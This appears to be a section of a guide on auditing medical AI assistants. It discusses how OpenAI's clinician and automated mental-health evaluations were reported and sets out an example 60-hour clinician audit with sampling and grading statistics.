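Auditors often look for prompts likely to make a model fail, because ordinary prompts may not test the danger at all. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.05% of messages contain signs of suicidal thoughts or intent. A random sample of 100 messages would have only a 5% chance of including at least one such message.

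As with HealthBench Professional, results on hard prompts don't estimate performance in ordinary use. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) reports that 1.5% of the model's replies in the simulated conversations broke the mental health policy. When OpenAI had the model reply to a representative sample of de-identified conversations, the estimated rate was 0.0027%, more than 500 times lower.

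Much of that gap exists because the lower figure counts replies to everyone, including people asking for recipes or computer code. OpenAI had estimated in 2025 that 0.01% of messages showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. If every unsafe reply had been to one of these messages, 27% of the replies to them would have been unsafe. The estimates come from different dates and methods, so the 27% is only illustrative. But failures can be rare across all users and still frequent among the few at risk, so auditors should report the rate for relevant conversations separately.

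Testing on prompts that an earlier model failed also makes its successor look better. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that the share of acceptable responses on a mental health test rose from 27.3% for the August version of GPT-5 to 92.6% for the October version. OpenAI had built the test around cases that its existing models handled badly. If two models are equally safe overall but fail on different prompts, a test made from the first model's failures will favour the second. The October version clearly improved on those cases, but the size of the gain doesn't apply to other conversations.

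The team could use 50 ordinary prompts and 50 hard ones. Suppose hard cases make up 2% of real messages, and the assistant fails on 15 of the 50 hard prompts and none of the ordinary ones. Its estimated failure rate in use is 0.02 × 30%, or 0.6%. However, the failure rate on ordinary prompts could still be as high as 5.8% with no failures in 50, so the overall rate could be above 6%. The team can learn what to fix from the hard prompts, but it needs many more ordinary ones to show that the assistant is safe in general use.

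### OpenAI's work with clinicians on mental health

For its October 2025 update to ChatGPT, OpenAI combined written answers, absolute ratings and comparisons between models. More than 170 psychiatrists, psychologists and primary care practitioners from a network of nearly 300 clinicians took part. Each did one or more of four jobs: writing ideal responses, analysing the models' responses, rating their safety, and advising OpenAI on its approach.

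Psychiatrists and psychologists reviewed more than 1,800 responses to difficult conversations and compared the updated GPT-5 with earlier models. The table shows their results alongside those of OpenAI's automated tests and its estimates from real conversations. A response is "compliant" if it follows OpenAI's written guides, which describe ideal and undesired behaviour.

| Subject | Clinicians: undesired responses, compared with GPT-4o | Automated tests: compliant responses, before and after the update | Real use: non-compliant responses after the update |
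|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and other severe symptoms | 39% fewer (n = 677) | 27%, then 92% | 65% fewer |
| Suicide and self-harm | 52% fewer (n = 630) | 77%, then 91% | 65% fewer |
| Emotional reliance | 42% fewer (n = 507) | 50%, then 97% | about 80% fewer |

All three methods showed an improvement on all three subjects, which is better evidence than any one method alone. But the size of the improvement varied by method. In the automated tests, non-compliant responses fell by 89% for psychosis and mania and 94% for emotional reliance, about twice the reductions that clinicians found. Perhaps the earlier GPT-5 did worse than GPT-4o on these conversations, or perhaps the automated graders were more lenient than the clinicians. A news report, heise's *ChatGPT*, said it was unclear why OpenAI had used a different model for comparison.

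OpenAI's most important omission is how often clinicians judged responses undesired. A 39% reduction could mean a fall from 50% to about 31%, or from 10% to about 6%. The three sample sizes add up to 1,814, so they probably count responses from all the models together. If clinicians saw about 340 responses from each of two models, the fall from 50% would be far too large to be chance, but the fall from 10% could be chance. OpenAI also doesn't separate responses that were cold or unhelpful from those that could have led to a death.

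The clinicians agreed on 71% to 77% of verdicts, which OpenAI calls fair reliability. Interpreting that agreement also requires the failure rates, which are missing. The corresponding kappas would be 0.42 to 0.54 if half the responses were undesired, but 0.09 to 0.28 if only a fifth were, and the low end of that second range is little better than chance.

OpenAI also does not say how many clinicians judged each response, whether they knew which model had written it, or how it settled disagreements. Some raters may have written ideal responses or advised on the policies, which might incline them to approve of outputs that follow their own advice. Neither the announcement nor the addendum gives how often the automated graders agreed with clinicians.

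OpenAI's 2026 updates describe new tests but no comparable round of clinicians' ratings. In February, *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) announced the simulated long conversations. In May, *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) introduced short notes that carry warning signs from one conversation to another. Clinicians advised on when ChatGPT should create these notes and how long it should use them. The related training improved safe responses by 50% in long conversations about suicide and self-harm, but OpenAI again gives no starting rate. The notes scored 4.34 out of 5 for accuracy in more than 4,000 evaluations. OpenAI does not say who or what did the scoring.

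In September, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reported that Astra did better than GPT-5.6 Sol on difficult conversations about self-harm and in all six areas tested for users under 18. OpenAI cautions that the results for younger users do not show how often failures happen in typical use.

### What an auditor should disclose

Many of the missing details are on the checklist in *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a reporting standard for tests of whether a model could help someone misuse chemicals or biological agents. Its 28 criteria range from the threat a test represents to the conclusions drawn from it. The criteria about grading work just as well for medicine. The table applies some of them to OpenAI's account, which wasn't written to meet this standard, and to an invented audit by the six clinicians.

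| What to disclose | OpenAI's 2025 account | The six clinicians' audit |
|---|---|---|
| Number and qualifications of graders | Psychiatrists and psychologists, number not given | Four GPs and two anticoagulation pharmacists |
| Recruitment and affiliations | OpenAI's own network of clinicians | Paid by the team; none helped to build the assistant |
| Blinding | Not given | Version names hidden, outputs in random order |
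| Graders per output | Not given | Two, then three others if the first two disagree |
| Agreement | 71–77% | 80%, with kappa and the full counts |
| Validation of automatic grading | Not given | Judge model compared with clinicians on 200 outputs |

Under STREAM, evaluators who use automatic grading should also report the name of the judge model, any changes made to it, and an example of its instructions. In one of the standard's example answers, three experts with doctorates regrade a random tenth of the responses, and the evaluator publishes the correlation between their grades and the automatic ones.

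Another model answer would be risky to copy in a safety audit. Its graders discuss each disagreement for 15 minutes, and the evaluator excludes the responses they still can't agree on, which make up 7% of the total. An auditor who did this might exclude the most dangerous outputs, since the psychiatrists who rated mental health responses disagreed most on some of the most serious subjects. It is safer to keep disputed outputs in the total and report them as unresolved.

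In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) checked reports on three leading models from spring 2025 against the standard, which they had helped to write. Of the 23 criteria, eight were each fully met by at least one report for at least one test, and seven were not even partly met by any report. No report included an example question or a description of what results would have changed its conclusions.

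The answer format can also change how two models compare. On a virology test, OpenAI's o1 and o3 both scored 59% when they had to choose a single answer. When they had to find all the correct answers, o1 scored 35% and o3 scored 44%. From the first result alone, a reader would conclude that o3, the newer model, knew no more virology than o1.

A complete report can still describe a bad audit. McCaslin and colleagues say that the STREAM checklist assesses the quality of reporting and should not be used to judge whether a model is safe. The checklist gives outsiders the information they need to find an audit's flaws. It also helps if the auditor can speak independently. SecureBio, which tests models for biological risks, publishes its own assessment alongside the developer's where disclosure is appropriate, and issues corrections if it finds errors or changes its mind.

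### Dangerous answers, private messages and distress

An ideal answer about warfarin is safe to write down, but a complete and correct answer to a question about making a virus spread more easily could help someone cause an epidemic if the file leaked. Experts can instead specify what a safe answer must and must not contain, without writing out the dangerous details. For example, they might require the model to decline to give a method, and forbid named genetic changes, usable laboratory conditions and advice on fixing a failed experiment.

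This works less well for testing whether a model can give the dangerous answer, because graders then need to know what a correct answer looks like, and access to the answer key has to be restricted. McCaslin and colleagues recommend publishing examples with the sensitive parts blacked out and letting an independent body, such as a government AI safety institute, see the rest and confirm the developer's account. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers* (2025) proposes three levels of disclosure for biological safety tests, to balance openness against the risk of spreading dangerous information.

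In *MedDialogRubrics* (2026), three experts vote separately on each proposed criterion, and it is kept if at least two approve. That is reasonable for most criteria, but a majority vote on forbidden elements carries the same risk as one on safety verdicts. If one expert votes to keep a criterion for a forbidden element and cites a supporting source, it should stay until someone shows that it is wrong.

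As with rubrics for training, a forbidden element should fail an output outright. *ClinConsensus* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) gave each of 2,500 Chinese medical cases 30 equally weighted yes-or-no criteria. Physicians' answers met about ten on average, so the researchers made ten the threshold for earning any credit. They acknowledge that this threshold is not a safety standard and that unweighted criteria do not replace a full safety audit.

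Real messages make the most realistic prompts, but they contain private information. Removing names may not be enough, since an unusual illness and a small town can together identify someone. Some of the experts who worked with Zheng and colleagues wrote original cases, and others rewrote de-identified real ones. Rewriting a case to disguise the patient can also change medically relevant details, so a second clinician should check that details such as age and kidney function still lead to the same advice.

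Consent can also affect who is in the sample. For its GPT-5.6 forecasts, OpenAI used only conversations from people who allow it to use their data to improve its models. People who discuss suicide or psychosis may be less likely to give permission, so the sample could leave out some of those most at risk. If clinicians read real conversations, the team needs to decide beforehand whom the clinicians should tell if someone appears to be in danger.

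Psychiatrists are used to talking about suicide, but an audit could have them read dozens of conversations about it in an afternoon. The team should tell clinicians what the material contains before they accept the work, spread the worst cases across sessions, offer someone to talk to, and let people skip a case or stop without losing pay. Someone else should judge the skipped cases. Otherwise, the most disturbing conversations would be the most likely to be missing from the results, and the assistant might look safer than it is.

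### A combined audit in 60 hours

The six clinicians can split into two groups of three, each taking 50 of the 100 prompts. For each prompt, one member of the group writes what a safe answer must and must not contain, and the other two judge the outputs. The other group later settles any disagreements between the two judges. The times are assumptions. Four minutes per verdict is realistic only because the written expectations tell the clinicians what to look for.

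| Step | Work | Hours |
|---|---|---|
| Practise and agree on levels of severity | 6 clinicians × 30 minutes | 3.0 |
| Write expectations | 100 prompts × 9 minutes | 15.0 |
| Give verdicts on outputs | 200 outputs × 2 clinicians × 4 minutes | 26.7 |
| Give verdicts on planted dangerous outputs | 10 outputs × 2 clinicians × 4 minutes | 1.3 |
| Compare outputs that pass | 60 prompts × 2 clinicians × 2 minutes | 4.0 |
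| Settle split verdicts | 40 outputs × 3 clinicians × 5 minutes | 10.0 |
| Total | | 60.0 |

The clinicians write the expectations before anyone sees an output, so that the outputs don't anchor them. For the warfarin message, the expectations would match the "must include" and "unacceptable" rows in the record of its reference answer. One clinician's list may miss something, so the judges can also fail an output for an unlisted danger. They should record the danger, and the team should then check the other version's output for it.

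Each verdict is a pass or a fail, and each fail gets a severity level. A level 1 answer is inadequate but unlikely to cause harm, a level 2 answer could delay care or cause a temporary injury, and a level 3 answer could cause death or lasting injury. Outputs A and B on warfarin would both fail at level 3, even though A is better.

A clinician who passes both outputs for a prompt immediately chooses the better one, while both are fresh in mind. The team counts only the choices on prompts where both outputs ultimately pass. Two votes on each of 60 prompts are equivalent to about 51 independent votes after allowing for design effects, which is enough to detect a win rate of about 70% but not a small lead.

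When the first two clinicians disagree about whether an output passes, three clinicians from the other group judge it without seeing the earlier verdicts. The majority of the five decides, except that an output the majority would pass stays on a separate list of unresolved dangers if any of the five put it at level 3. The 40 split verdicts in the table correspond to 80% agreement. If the clinicians agreed only as often as OpenAI's did, there would be 46 to 58 splits, which could take up to 4.5 more hours. In that case, the team should drop the comparisons, because finding out which answers are safe is more urgent than comparing the safe ones.

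The ten planted outputs show how often the clinicians pass dangerous answers. Suppose they wrongly pass them in four of 20 verdicts. If those verdicts concern four different outputs, at least one clinician caught each danger. But if both clinicians passed the same two outputs, the panel missed a fifth of the planted dangers, and the team should assume that it also missed some in the real outputs.

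The results might look like this:

| Outcome | Prompts |
|---|---|
| Both versions pass | 60 |
| Only the new version fails, at level 1 | 15 |
| Only the old version fails, at level 1 | 5 |
| Both versions fail, at level 3 | 20 |

The new version fails on 35 prompts and the old one on 25. Both fail on 20 prompts, only the new one fails on 15, and only the old one fails on 5. If the two were equally likely to be the one that fails, a split as uneven as 15 to 5 would occur only about 4% of the time. The new version could still win 60 of the 100 pairwise comparisons by winning on 43 of the 60 prompts where both pass, 12 of the 20 where both fail, and the 5 where only the old one fails. Given these results, neither version should answer patients without supervision, and the team should fix the 20 level 3 failures before discussing which version people prefer.

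After the repairs, a judge model can use the clinicians' expectations to look for rarer failures. Each version could answer every prompt 15 times, giving 3,000 outputs. Clinicians would check every output the judge flags and a random 100 of the rest. At four minutes each, the random 100 would take one clinician nearly seven hours. If none of those 100 were dangerous, up to 3% of the unflagged outputs still could be, which is almost 90 outputs if the judge flagged very few. The 3,000 outputs cover only the original 100 prompts. To test the assistant in other situations, the clinicians would have to write expectations for new prompts.
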